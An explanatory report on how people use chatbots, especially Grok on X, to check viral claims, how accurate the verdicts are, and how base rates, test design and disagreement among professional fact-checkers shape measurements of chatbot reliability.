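# How reliable chatbots are as instant fact-checkers

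## How people ask chatbots to check viral claims

Since early 2025, many people have used chatbots to check whether things they see online are true. Some paste the claim into an app such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others ask publicly on the social network X, where they can reply to a post and tag Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the platform. Grok's answer appears beneath the question about a minute later. The habit spread as technology companies were cutting back on human fact-checkers, the South African broadcaster eNCA reported in *Hey chatbot, is this true?*, a piece on the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025. Users who turned to chatbots during that conflict often got more false information.

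### Fact-checks, verdicts and notes

A fact-check is an investigation of a public claim that ends in a reasoned judgement. The verdict is the label that sums up the judgement, such as true, false or mixed. Labels differ between organisations. PolitiFact, a US organisation that rates political statements, uses six, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

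Professional fact-checkers are journalists and organisations that check claims and publish their reasons. Many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network or its European counterpart, whose members agree to common standards. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, used a dataset of 39 such organisations, which published 117,993 fact-check reports in English between 1995 and 2025. Professionals have limited staff and look for claims that evidence can settle and that are spreading widely, whereas a chatbot answers whatever users send it.

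X also runs Community Notes, a system in which volunteers check posts. An enrolled user writes a short note on a post, links to sources, and marks the post as either "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A scoring program then looks for agreement among people who usually disagree. It estimates each rater's leanings from past ratings and credits the note with the support that those leanings do not explain. X displays a note beneath the post only if it scores high enough and marks the post as misleading. Of the 3,133,544 notes in the public data of 1 October 2026, only about 8.5% held the "Helpful" status that display requires. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied posts that users had asked Grok about in the spring of 2025 and found that helpful notes, when they arrived, came a median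 of 21 hours after the post.

### One request, from doubt to reply

A user who doubts a post on X can ask Grok to check it by replying to the post and including the bot's account name, @grok, and the bot answers in the thread. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median verification request came 6.03 hours after the post it concerned, later than for any other type of request. Convenience is a large part of the appeal. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News pointed out that users can tag Grok as soon as they see a doubtful post, without leaving the platform.

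Wack and Warren collected 47,899 fact-checking queries from January and February 2026 and noted that nearly all of them amount to "is this true?" Grok must therefore work out from the post above the question what "this" refers to. That is not always obvious, because one post can combine a statistic, a quotation and a video while the user doubts only one of them. Among the queries Grok answered, 89.8% concerned whether a stated fact was true, about 5% whether an image or video was authentic, and 4.6% whether a quotation was real.

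A language model learns from text gathered up to a certain date, so it doesn't know about later events unless it can look them up. Grok and many other public chatbots therefore search the web for current information before they answer, as the vaccine alliance Gavi explains in *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news*. Grok also draws on current discussion on X. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that it still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. Users often can't see which sources a chatbot used. Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the remaining 9.8% offered no support.

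The reply then appears publicly under the question. In early 2026 the median delay was 59 seconds, and the middle half of replies took between 45 and 75 seconds. Bobek and colleagues measured a median of 2.68 minutes in spring 2025, but their figure covers all kinds of requests, including requests for images, so the difference doesn't come only from faster replies. X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times. The median reply in 2025 had only 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers, which suggests that the verdict mostly serves the person who asked for it.

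Grok writes its verdicts in prose, so researchers who want to count them have to sort the replies into labels. Wack and Warren used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to assign each reply one of four labels: true, false, mixed or declined. To check the model's labels, two people sorted 100 of the replies by hand. They agreed with each other on 84, and each agreed with the model on 74. When both people chose either true or false, they almost always chose the same one. The hard part was deciding when a reply with caveats still counted as true or false, and ordinary readers of the thread face the same difficulty.

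A thread described by the Indian news site The Quint shows how much a chatbot's verdict can depend on the wording of the request. A post compared two Indian states, Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, using ASER, a survey of children's schooling. One user tagged Grok, which seemed to endorse the post and replied that there was "no agenda, just numbers talking". Another user wanted a second opinion and asked Perplexity, a search-based chatbot that also has an account on X. It too found the claim true. A third user then gave Perplexity a more detailed prompt, and it replied that directly comparing the two states on this survey might be misleading. This prompt had led it to check the comparison and not only the numbers.

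### How common the habit is

The largest count comes from Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), who tried to collect every English-language fact-check request that users addressed to Grok or Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The early version of their paper, *@Grok Is This True?*, gives 1,671,841 requests. A later version, which Wack and Warren cite, gives 1,555,275, and Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, reported an estimate of almost 1.4 million. Even the lowest of these totals is more than ten times the number of reports that the 39 professional organisations published in three decades. The comparison somewhat favours the bots, since many requests concern the same viral post and a tag takes seconds to write.

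Use seems to have grown since. The later total is roughly 6,400 requests a day for both bots, in any English wording. Wack and Warren searched more narrowly, taking a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok and contained one of a few set phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". Scaled up, that sample gives about 8,100 requests a day in January and February 2026 for Grok alone. Mantzarlis estimated that tens of thousands of people asked Grok for a fact-check every day in March 2026, which is compatible with the other figures after allowing for different phrasings and other languages. Indicator now keeps a public tracker of the posts that draw the most requests, reasoning that when many people ask whether a post is true, it's a good sign that the post contains either misinformation or news.

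It is less certain what share of the bots' work these requests make up. Renault and colleagues found that requests for fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues put the share at 17.8%, based on a random sample of 169,137 prompts to Grok, in all languages, from 7 March to 28 May 2025. Different methods may explain part of the gap. Bobek and colleagues had Google's language model Gemma 3 read each prompt in context and assign it a single purpose. Its labels matched those of two research assistants reasonably well but far from perfectly (a balanced accuracy of 0.767, where 0.5 is chance). Their sample also covers only the first twelve weeks in which users could tag Grok's account.

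In the same sample, the largest group of prompts, 36.6%, asked for general information, such as who appears in a picture or where a surname comes from. Another 12.5% sought an opinion or support in an argument, and 4.4% asked for a post to be explained, summarised or translated. Requests for information and requests for verification overlap, because someone who asks where a photograph was taken may well be checking it. Most prompts, 79.8%, were replies in existing threads, so users mainly asked Grok to respond to something another person had posted. Only 48.9% of prompts were in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Arabic, so counts limited to English probably miss much of the checking.

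Politics was the most frequent subject, present in 38.0% of the exchanges, with entertainment close behind. In Wack and Warren's sample, which contains only verification requests, war and geopolitics was the most common named topic, narrowly ahead of politics and government. Nearly all of that sample predates the US and Israeli attack on Iran of 28 February 2026. Manipulated content spread in far greater volume and reached far more people in the war that followed than in earlier conflicts, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), so war's share of requests may have grown since.

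Few people seem to have made a habit of asking chatbots to check claims, at least at first. Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users invoked Grok only once and that 1.46% did so five times or more. The true share of one-time users must be lower than 76.8%, because the figures come from a sample of Grok's replies and a user who asked several times could easily appear in it once. The sample also dates from when the feature arrived, when many people were presumably trying it out. People who appeared once were more likely than repeat users to ask for verification (20.2% of their prompts, against 15%), while repeat users leaned more towards debate (18.6% against 10.3%). People seem to check a claim when a particular post bothers them.

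### Which party asks which bot

Renault and colleagues found that in the United States, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse held for Perplexity. In announcing the paper, co-author Rand reported that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity.

Users from both parties, however, more often asked about posts by Republicans, which were about twice as likely to draw a request. Republican accounts may post more doubtful material, and both bots did rate their posts as inaccurate more often. The difference could also reflect which accounts get the most attention on X. Republicans questioned their own side's posts too, which is evidence against the idea that partisans tag a friendly bot only to attack the other side.

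### Requests that are not really questions

Some people write "@grok is this true?" to mock the author of a post or to joke under obvious satire, rather than to check a claim. Estimates of how common this is vary about fivefold. Renault and colleagues set aside roughly 5% of the bots' answers as humorous, while Bobek and colleagues classed 9.9% of all prompts to Grok as humour. Wack and Warren asked Claude to judge each query against the post it replied to, without showing it Grok's answer, and found that 24.4% were rhetorical or contained no real question.

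The three shares have different denominators (answers, prompts of every kind, and queries that contain a verification phrase), which explains some of the spread. Wack and Warren's main analysis leaves out queries about deleted posts and about replies deep in a thread. Claude classified 31,696 of the remaining 36,675 queries as sincere, which puts the insincere share under 14% and narrows the spread further. The higher figure seems to come largely from the excluded queries, where a coder may have had less information. When Wack and Warren dropped every insincere query, none of their main results moved by more than two percentage points, and Grok still judged about half of the doubted posts to be true.

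### Checking in private apps

The evidence so far comes from X, where there is a public record. Most chatbot use happens elsewhere. In a February 2026 survey of US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026), 44% said they ever used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 8% Grok. Only the user and the company can see a question typed into one of these apps, so outside researchers have to rely on what people say they do.

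The broadest survey evidence is in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), from the Reuters Institute, the journalism research centre at Oxford. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% of respondents in a year, and was 17% in the youngest age group. Of the people who used chatbots for news, 33% had asked one to assess how reliable a news source was, which works out to around 3% of the public. This is only a rough proxy for checking viral claims, because a source's reliability is a separate question from whether a given post is true, and people's memories of their own habits are unreliable. The practice ranked higher in places with low press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there may be turning to chatbots because they doubt other sources.

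Pew surveyed 5,273 U.S. adults from 12 to 18 October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections. Of these, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections, the local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Fact-checking and finding out where candidates stood were among the most common purposes.

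## Choosing the claims and the chatbot version to test

A chatbot's accuracy on viral claims depends heavily on which claims a tester chooses, and most of all on the base rate, the share of those claims that are true. Testers often take their claims from professional fact-checkers, who have already supplied the verdicts, and those claims are overwhelmingly false. The posts that users doubt seem to be split much more evenly between true and false.

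### Fact-checkers mostly pick false claims

The previous section compared the bots' output with that of 39 organisations, all of which appear in the *FACTors* dataset. To build it, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) collected 118,112 fact-checks and converted each organisation's own verdicts to six common ratings: true, partially true, false, misleading, unverifiable and other. They matched the short, common verdicts by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks, and trained a language model to rate the rest. On fact-checks not used in its training, the model chose the right rating 84.9% of the time.

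Wack and Warren used this dataset to work out how often professionals confirm a claim. Of the 115,952 claims with one of the first four ratings, 8% were judged true, or 11% with "mostly true" included. Ambiguous labels don't explain the low figure, because a recount without them gave 7.6%. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 fact-checks, the median share of true verdicts was 1.1%, but Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, reached 73.7%. True verdicts fell from 13% of output in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024.

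Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found that PolitiFact rated 10.95% of its claims true or mostly true in articles from January 2016 to August 2022, while Snopes rated 28.65% that way. The same chatbot could therefore score quite differently on the two archives. Displayed Community Notes would make a still more lopsided test, since all of them mark a post as misleading.

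### What users doubt

Wack and Warren wanted to measure how often the posts that people question are accurate. They started with 47,899 queries, and removing deleted posts and replies left 36,675 queries about 29,294 posts. They recovered Grok's answers to 30,390 of these queries, and 23,572 of the answers gave a clear verdict of true or false. When a post had more than one clear verdict, they counted only the first. This gave them verdicts on 19,042 posts, and Grok called 51.4% of them true.

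Other ways of settling conflicting answers about a post changed the share by at most 0.7 points. Counting every query separately lowered it to 46.9%, because posts that Grok judged false drew more queries. The share stayed near half across subjects, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate. It was 49.1% among the fifth of posts with the most likes and 54.9% among the fifth with the fewest.

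The weakness of the result is that "true" here means only that Grok rated the claim true. The two human coders described earlier checked only Claude's labels, not the claims. To test the verdicts, Wack and Warren gave 600 of the queried posts to Perplexity's search-based model, 200 for each of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts, without showing it Grok's answer. Where Perplexity reached a clear conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones.

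Those two rates can be used to correct Grok's share of "true" verdicts. Out of every 100 queries that drew a clear verdict, Grok answered "true" to 46.9. Perplexity would confirm 84.2% of these, or 39.5. It would also overturn 20.2% of the 53.1 "false" verdicts, which adds 10.7 true claims. The corrected share is 50.2%, with an interval of 46.3% to 54.3%. The share changes little because the disagreements in the two directions nearly cancel out.

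However, Perplexity is also a language model and searches much the same web, so the two may share mistakes, as Wack and Warren acknowledge. It also saw only the text of each post, with a note if an image or video was attached. Deleted posts could also bias the result, because 11.5% of the queried posts had disappeared by August 2026 and false posts may be more likely to disappear. If every missing post had been false, and Grok had ruled on them as often as on the others, the share of true claims would fall to about 45%. For it to fall to the fact-checkers' 8%, more than four in five of Grok's "true" verdicts would have to be wrong. The exact figure is uncertain, but the gap between the two kinds of claims is almost certainly real, at least for English-language posts on X in early 2026.

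### One bot, two sets of claims

As a made-up example, suppose a bot gives the right verdict on 90% of false claims and 75% of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims with the fact-checkers' base rate, 920 are false and 80 are true. The bot gets 828 of the false claims and 60 of the true ones right, for a score of 89%. Out of 1,000 claims with the base rate of users' doubts, 486 are false and 514 are true. The bot gets 437 of the false claims and 386 of the true ones right, so its score drops to 82%.

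The reliability of each kind of verdict changes more between the two sets than the bot's score does. The bot is wrong in 20 of its 848 "false" verdicts in the first set and 129 of 566 in the second, where the claims were actually true. Wrong "true" verdicts fall from the first set to the second, as the table shows.

| | 8% of claims are true | 51.4% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| Bot's accuracy | 89% | 82% |
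| Share of its "false" verdicts that hit a true claim | 2% | 23% |
| Share of its "true" verdicts that hit a false claim | 61% | 11% |
| Accuracy of a bot that always answers "false" | 92% | 49% |

A bot that rejects everything beats the working bot on the first set. Something similar happened when Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to judge 2,554 claims from its own knowledge. Its accuracy was 71.0%, while answering "false" every time would have scored 67.9%. The model recognised 84.6% of the false claims but only 42.1% of the true ones. Results from a small model with no web search are weak evidence about Grok or ChatGPT today, but accuracy alone would hide this problem in any model.

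The bias is greatest when every claim in a test is false, because a bot that always answered "false" would get a perfect score. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put 10 provably false claims to 11 chatbots in January 2026 and found that the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. That is a reasonable way to measure how readily chatbots spread known falsehoods, but it can't show how often they reject true news.

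Testers can avoid the problem by reporting accuracy on true and false claims separately, or by averaging the two. The average, called balanced accuracy, is 82.5% for the imaginary bot on both sets and 50% for the bot that always answers "false". With both rates, readers can work out how likely a verdict is to be right for any mix of true and false claims.

The example assumes that the two rates stay the same when the claims change, but they may not. True claims that sound doubtful could be harder to confirm than the true claims that fact-checkers choose. Difficulty also varies within a test. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims taken from chatbot answers to questions about misleading social media content. All six models tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than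 on supplementary ones, and the overall scores did not show this difference.

### Claims whose fact-check is already online

Once a fact-checker has published a verdict, a chatbot with web search may find it. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact designed its trial around this possibility. From February 2026, its reporters put a question about each claim to several chatbots just before publishing their article, and asked again afterwards. Three models wrongly identified a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real before the article was published, and all three gave the correct answer afterwards. Wrong answers weren't always corrected after publication, but several of the corrected ones cited Full Fact's work. ASL19 observed that some accurate answers about the war in Iran from Grok's public account also cited professional fact-checkers.

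A test that uses old claims measures, in part, how well a bot finds an existing answer. That skill is useful when an old rumour returns, but people often ask about a post while it is new. Of the 968 posts in Wack and Warren's data that displayed a Community Note, only 55 did so before someone first asked Grok about them. The median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. Stanford Cyber Policy Center noted that most claims in a test of commercial models predated the evaluation, so performance on breaking news could be worse.

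Lu and Setiawan estimated how much a model benefits from evidence published after a claim. They dated the web pages supplied with AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims with human verdicts. They then gave Qwen3-14B each claim twice, once with only the pages they could date to before the claim and once with all the pages. The full set raised accuracy by 6.3 points, to 84.4%. For 54% of the claims they found no earlier page, so part of the gain came from giving the model something to read rather than from hindsight. Where earlier evidence existed, the gain was 3.1 points, which they treat as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. On a second benchmark, QuanTemp++, the gain was close to zero because few of its pages were published after the claims.

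These figures probably understate the help a public chatbot can get, because Lu and Setiawan removed fact-checkers' own pages from the evidence. A chatbot that searches the open web can find those pages and read the verdict.

A model may also remember an outcome from its training text. To test for this, Lu and Setiawan replaced the names in each claim with placeholders, so that a sentence about Russia developing a COVID-19 vaccine no longer mentioned Russia or COVID-19. Qwen3-14B switched from accepting that claim with certainty to rejecting it with certainty. Across the test, the share of true claims it recognised fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, while its overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. Removing names also removes information needed to check a claim, so they ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, a model whose training text predates almost all the claims. It became more likely to accept the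 claims without the names. Memory probably explains much of Qwen's drop, although the comparison is imperfect because GPT-2-XL judged the claims so poorly even with the names.

Sometimes the right verdict on a claim changes. In April 2020 Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again because the lab-leak hypothesis had begun to attract serious attention. A tester therefore has to choose the date for which the correct verdict is determined, and ideally should ask the bot at about that time.

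### Rewording the claim before the test

Datasets such as FACTors store a short statement of each claim without the post it came from. A fact-checker has already decided what the post asserts, but a bot must do this itself when a user tags it with "is this true?" Full Fact's reporters also prepared the input by writing a neutral question that a reader might reasonably ask. Preparing claims in these ways can make a test easier. When Niwa and colleagues added the surrounding question and answer to a claim, all four open models they tested scored lower.

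Careless rewording can give the answer away. Some organisations don't publish the claim separately from the article, so Altuncu and colleagues had to extract it from the page's title or description and strip out 105 stock phrases, such as "Here's the truth". One title in their data begins "No, HAARP can't create floods", referring to an American research programme that features in conspiracy theories. A tester who used that title as the claim would be telling the model that the claim is false.

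Small differences in wording can also change which verdict is right. Lee and colleagues describe a rumour that members of the US Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Snopes rated one version, in which they had voted for the raise in 2022, false. PolitiFact rated a looser version mostly false, because lawmakers' office budgets had risen even though their salaries had not. If a tester pairs one site's wording with the other site's verdict, a bot can be marked wrong for a sound answer. Wording can also change a bot's verdict, as the thread about Indian school surveys showed. A careful test would include the original post with a bare question as well as the polished version of the claim.

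### Through an API or in the app

Most researchers access a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a program send it questions automatically. The public uses the deployed bot, in an app or a thread, where the company adds its own hidden instructions, search tools and settings. Full Fact's trial led to a dispute over whether API tests show how the deployed bot performs. Full Fact used APIs to test ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro), and identified 39 major errors in the first five months.

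OpenAI objected that an API test does not reproduce how ChatGPT typically works for consumers. It added that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts, and that using the underlying image or video files might have produced different results. Google objected that the trial had used outdated models through a developer channel. It said it had retested the claims on the Gemini website, where the bot "consistently debunked" them. X did not respond.

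OpenAI is right that the two versions differ, especially in how they search. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that GPT-5.4-mini searched the web for only 50.3% of the requests it received through the API. It cited 21 websites in its English answers, while the ChatGPT product cited 641. The comparison isn't exact, since the consumer product may run a larger model, but a chatbot that doesn't search is unlikely to have information about a picture from that morning.

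Other comparisons also found differences in sources. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's API only partly reproduces the pages that ChatGPT retrieves, with a better match on websites than on individual pages. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 health questions to GPT-5.4 through both the app and the API, with search on. The pages cited overlapped by an average of 10.9%. Much of that difference is ordinary variation, since repeating a question within the same version gave an overlap of only 17% to 18%. The medical content differed much less than the sources did. According to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), the app and the API often cited different sources even when they chose the same answer.

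The API version may still make fewer errors. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026, through the API and the website within seconds of each other. The API versions scored 3.4 points higher on average, with gaps ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. Giving the API versions approximations of the hidden instructions did not close the gap. Wang and colleagues switched web search off where they could and told Gemini not to use it, so their result doesn't show how the versions compare when both search the web. Renault and colleagues provide more direct evidence for Grok, whose API versions agreed with professional fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

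OpenAI's best argument is that the tested version lacked search, but this may not apply to Full Fact's trial. ChatGPT was one of the models that changed their answer about the Ryanair picture after the article appeared, which suggests that the version tested could search. The objection about links is stronger here. Many of the 39 errors concern images and videos, and a model that receives only a link may never see them. People do paste links into chatbots, so the trial covers a real use, but its results may not hold for someone who uploads a screenshot.

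Google's complaint about old models is fair for the two from the 2.5 generation, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Full Fact described that model as part of Google's most recent generation, and it appears in seven of the 33 errors from before publication. Google's retest is also weak evidence, because Google ran it after Full Fact had got in touch, when Gemini could already find the fact-checks. A fair retest would have used new claims that no one had checked.

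Full Fact listed the 39 errors without saying how many questions it had asked, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate for any version. Neither company raised this limitation.

Testing the deployed bot is slow. Wang and colleagues asked no more than 150 questions in any three-hour period to stay within the companies' limits, and they warn that terms of service may restrict automated use even for research. API testing will therefore probably remain the norm, and its scores apply only to the API version, search settings and date tested.

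## How often professional fact-checkers agree with each other

Professional fact-checkers, whose verdicts are often used to test chatbots, don't always agree with each other. When two of them choose among several labels for a doubtful claim, they pick the same one roughly 60% to 65% of the time. Established organisations mostly disagree about how misleading a claim is, and one rarely calls a claim true when another calls it false.

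This level of agreement is a fair benchmark for chatbots, but not an upper limit. Researchers often treat it as one because they don't expect a chatbot to match fact-checkers more often than fact-checkers match one another. But if fact-checkers make their mistakes independently, a chatbot that made none would agree with them more often than they agree with each other.

### Two organisations, one claim

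*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker, a column that gave misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". According to *Fact checking*, an archived overview of the field, Lim examined 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, and found only 77 statements that both had rated. The two organisations gave the same rating to 49 of these and close ratings to another 22, and differed more on the other six.

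The share of identical ratings, 63.6%, overstates how far the two judged alike, because some matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. To calculate it, a researcher takes the share of claims that each organisation put in each category, multiplies the two shares for each category, and adds up the products. The sum is how often the two would match if each kept its usual mix of ratings but handed them out at random. Kappa then compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

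kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Lim reported a kappa of 0.47, which Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) compared with their own results in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. With observed agreement of 63.6%, this kappa implies chance agreement of about 31.4%, since (0.636 − 0.314) / (1 − 0.314) = 0.47. PolitiFact and the Post therefore achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance. This form of kappa treats all mismatches equally, so "false" against "mostly false" counts as much disagreement as "false" against "true".

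An earlier draft of Lim's paper was harsher. In its abstract, quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim gave a kappa of 0.52 and called it "much lower than what is acceptable for social scientific coding". Lim also wrote that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", and headlines followed about fact-checkers who couldn't agree on what was true.

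The journalism institute Poynter (2017) checked the draft's tables and found no opposite ratings. Lim had put both organisations' ratings on a five-step scale, and no statement received the top rating from one and either of the bottom two from the other. She counted 14 opposites because she split the scale into a true half and a false half, so even adjacent ratings were contradictions if they fell on different sides of the line. Poynter found 15 cases split this way, and in seven of them the two ratings were one step apart.

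Glenn Kessler, who ran the Post's column, told Poynter that the study had missed the "fuzzy line" between Two and Three Pinocchios. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, called the matching of the two scales "overly rigid", because One Pinocchio could correspond to either Mostly True or Half True, and Two Pinocchios to either Half True or Mostly False. She compared fact-checkers' ratings to those critics give films and restaurants, describing them as snapshots that draw readers into a longer critique.

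Kessler and Holan were right about the supposed opposites, since 22 of the 28 mismatches in the published counts were close. But if Two Pinocchios can mean either Half True or Mostly False, as their replies suggest, a tester who uses the label as an answer key will sometimes mark a chatbot wrong for a verdict that the fact-checker would have accepted. No new claims can settle how the two scales relate, because the Post dropped the column after Kessler took a buyout in July 2025, according to Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026).

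### Lenient matching

Lee and colleagues used software, tuned on pairs of statements that Lim had matched by hand, to find claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. Of the 11,639 fact-checks that Snopes published between January 2016 and August 2022, 749 had a counterpart at PolitiFact. The two sites gave the same rating to 521 of these, or 69.6%. Merging true with mostly true, and false with mostly false, raised agreement only to 74.2%.

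Lee and colleagues then read the 228 pairs with different ratings and sorted them by cause. In 98 pairs, the ratings differed because Snopes uses a finer set of labels, which includes "miscaptioned" and "scam". In 59, the sites had focused on different parts of a story, as with the pay raise for members of Congress. In 57, the software had paired different claims, such as one that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 2021 and another that only one person died that day. In 13 more, the sites had rated the claim at different times. For example, Snopes rated a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack as unproven, and PolitiFact rated it false three days later.

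Only one real contradiction remained. In 2014, the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should face deportation and lose their citizenship. Both sites checked a claim that he had said this of illegal immigrants. Snopes read "anyone" as referring to immigrants and rated the claim mostly true, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim mostly false.

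Counting only one conflict in 749 claims overstates how often the sites agreed. The 57 wrongly paired claims don't test agreement and should be excluded. If the 98 differences in vocabulary count as agreement, the sites agreed on 619 of the remaining 692 claims, or 89%. The differences in focus and timing are real disagreements to a reader, who sees two different labels for the same rumour. The sites also did not always work independently, since PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the one by Snopes.

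*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact and the Post again, using statements that Donald Trump made during his first term. The Post listed 30,573 of these as false or misleading in a database. PolitiFact had rated 513 statements half true or worse, and 77.4% of them were also in the Post's database. Among statements rated on both scales, the correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly. The organisations agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact called "pants on fire", but the number of Pinocchios the Post gave to statements that PolitiFact called half true was nearly random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating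 land.

Markowitz and colleagues found near-complete agreement on the simpler question of whether a statement was false. Only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true appeared in the Post's database. They also drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random and looked for the same statements at Snopes and FactCheck.org, another US fact-checking site. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of them and Snopes had covered eight of those 21. Neither site had reached a different conclusion from PolitiFact's.

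Some of this agreement comes from the method. The Post's database includes only statements the Post considered misleading, so a statement it had checked and accepted would be missing, just like one it had never checked. PolitiFact's half-true statements were missing from the database more often than its false ones (35% against 21%), as one would expect if the Post had accepted some of them. The second comparison covered only 21 claims. If fact-checkers conflicted on one claim in ten, a sample of that size would still show no conflict about one time in nine.

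Agreement between fact-checkers also varies by subject. Lee and colleagues summarise a 2015 study in which Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared three fact-checkers on broad political disputes. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism.

### Fact-checkers who rate the same items separately

Comparisons of published fact-checks leave out every claim that only one organisation checked, and a later article can borrow from an earlier one. Researchers can avoid both problems by hiring fact-checkers to rate the same items without conferring.

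Allen and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers through the freelancing site Upwork to assess 207 news articles. The articles came from a set supplied by Facebook, which was weighted towards health and civic topics, widely shared posts and content that Facebook's models had flagged as likely to be false. The fact-checkers spent up to 30 minutes researching each article, then labelled it "true", "misleading", "false" or "not sure". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, and two of the three agreed on another 42.0%. For the remaining 8.7%, each chose a different label.

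These figures imply that a pair of fact-checkers gave the same label 49.3% + 42.0%/3 = 63.3% of the time on average, because every pair agrees when all three fact-checkers do, and one pair in three agrees when only two do. PolitiFact and the Post agreed almost exactly as often. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38, which Allen and colleagues describe as only "fair". It is lower than Lim's 0.47 because the agreement expected by chance was higher, at about 41%.

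Careless work doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Allen and colleagues had the fact-checkers discuss their differences on a trial set of 20 articles, and found reasoned disagreements rather than misunderstandings. The fact-checkers also rated each article's accuracy on seven-point scales. The average correlation between pairs of fact-checkers was 0.62 overall, 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest. Four professional journalists later rated the same articles and agreed only slightly more, with an average correlation of 0.67.

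Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, measured agreement on new stories, which might be harder to judge because nobody has published a fact-check yet. They sent popular articles to professionals from leading national media organisations within a day or so of publication. Most articles got five ratings, each "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". Fleiss's kappa was 0.42, no worse than Allen and colleagues' result. However, the set included many articles from mainstream outlets, which were probably easier to confirm than Allen and colleagues' articles from Facebook. In one batch of 155 articles, "could not determine" was the most common verdict for 16.

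Renault and colleagues studied posts on X that users had asked a bot to check. In the February 2026 version of their paper, human fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0% of ratings for 100 posts. According to Wack and Warren, a later version gives 59.3% for three hired professionals on 188 posts, and Grok-3 agreed with the professionals almost as often as they agreed with each other. The margin of error for a sample of 100 posts is up to nine points either way, so the drop between versions may only reflect which posts were included.

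The most recent result comes from *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' answers about news. Specialists with fact-checking experience marked single claims from those answers true or false. They were to choose "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted the claim. Even with two labels and a written standard, agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha (margin of error 0.26 to 0.51). Experts in the same project agreed much more on whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72).

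Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it can handle items with different numbers of raters. It is usually close to Fleiss's kappa when every item has the same number of raters. Most of the experts' disagreements came from how strictly they applied the standard. For example, one claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most states" requires.

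### Why the figures differ

The studies' results differ less than their headline numbers suggest. The pairwise figures for Allen and colleagues and for Wilde and colleagues were calculated for this report from the published results.

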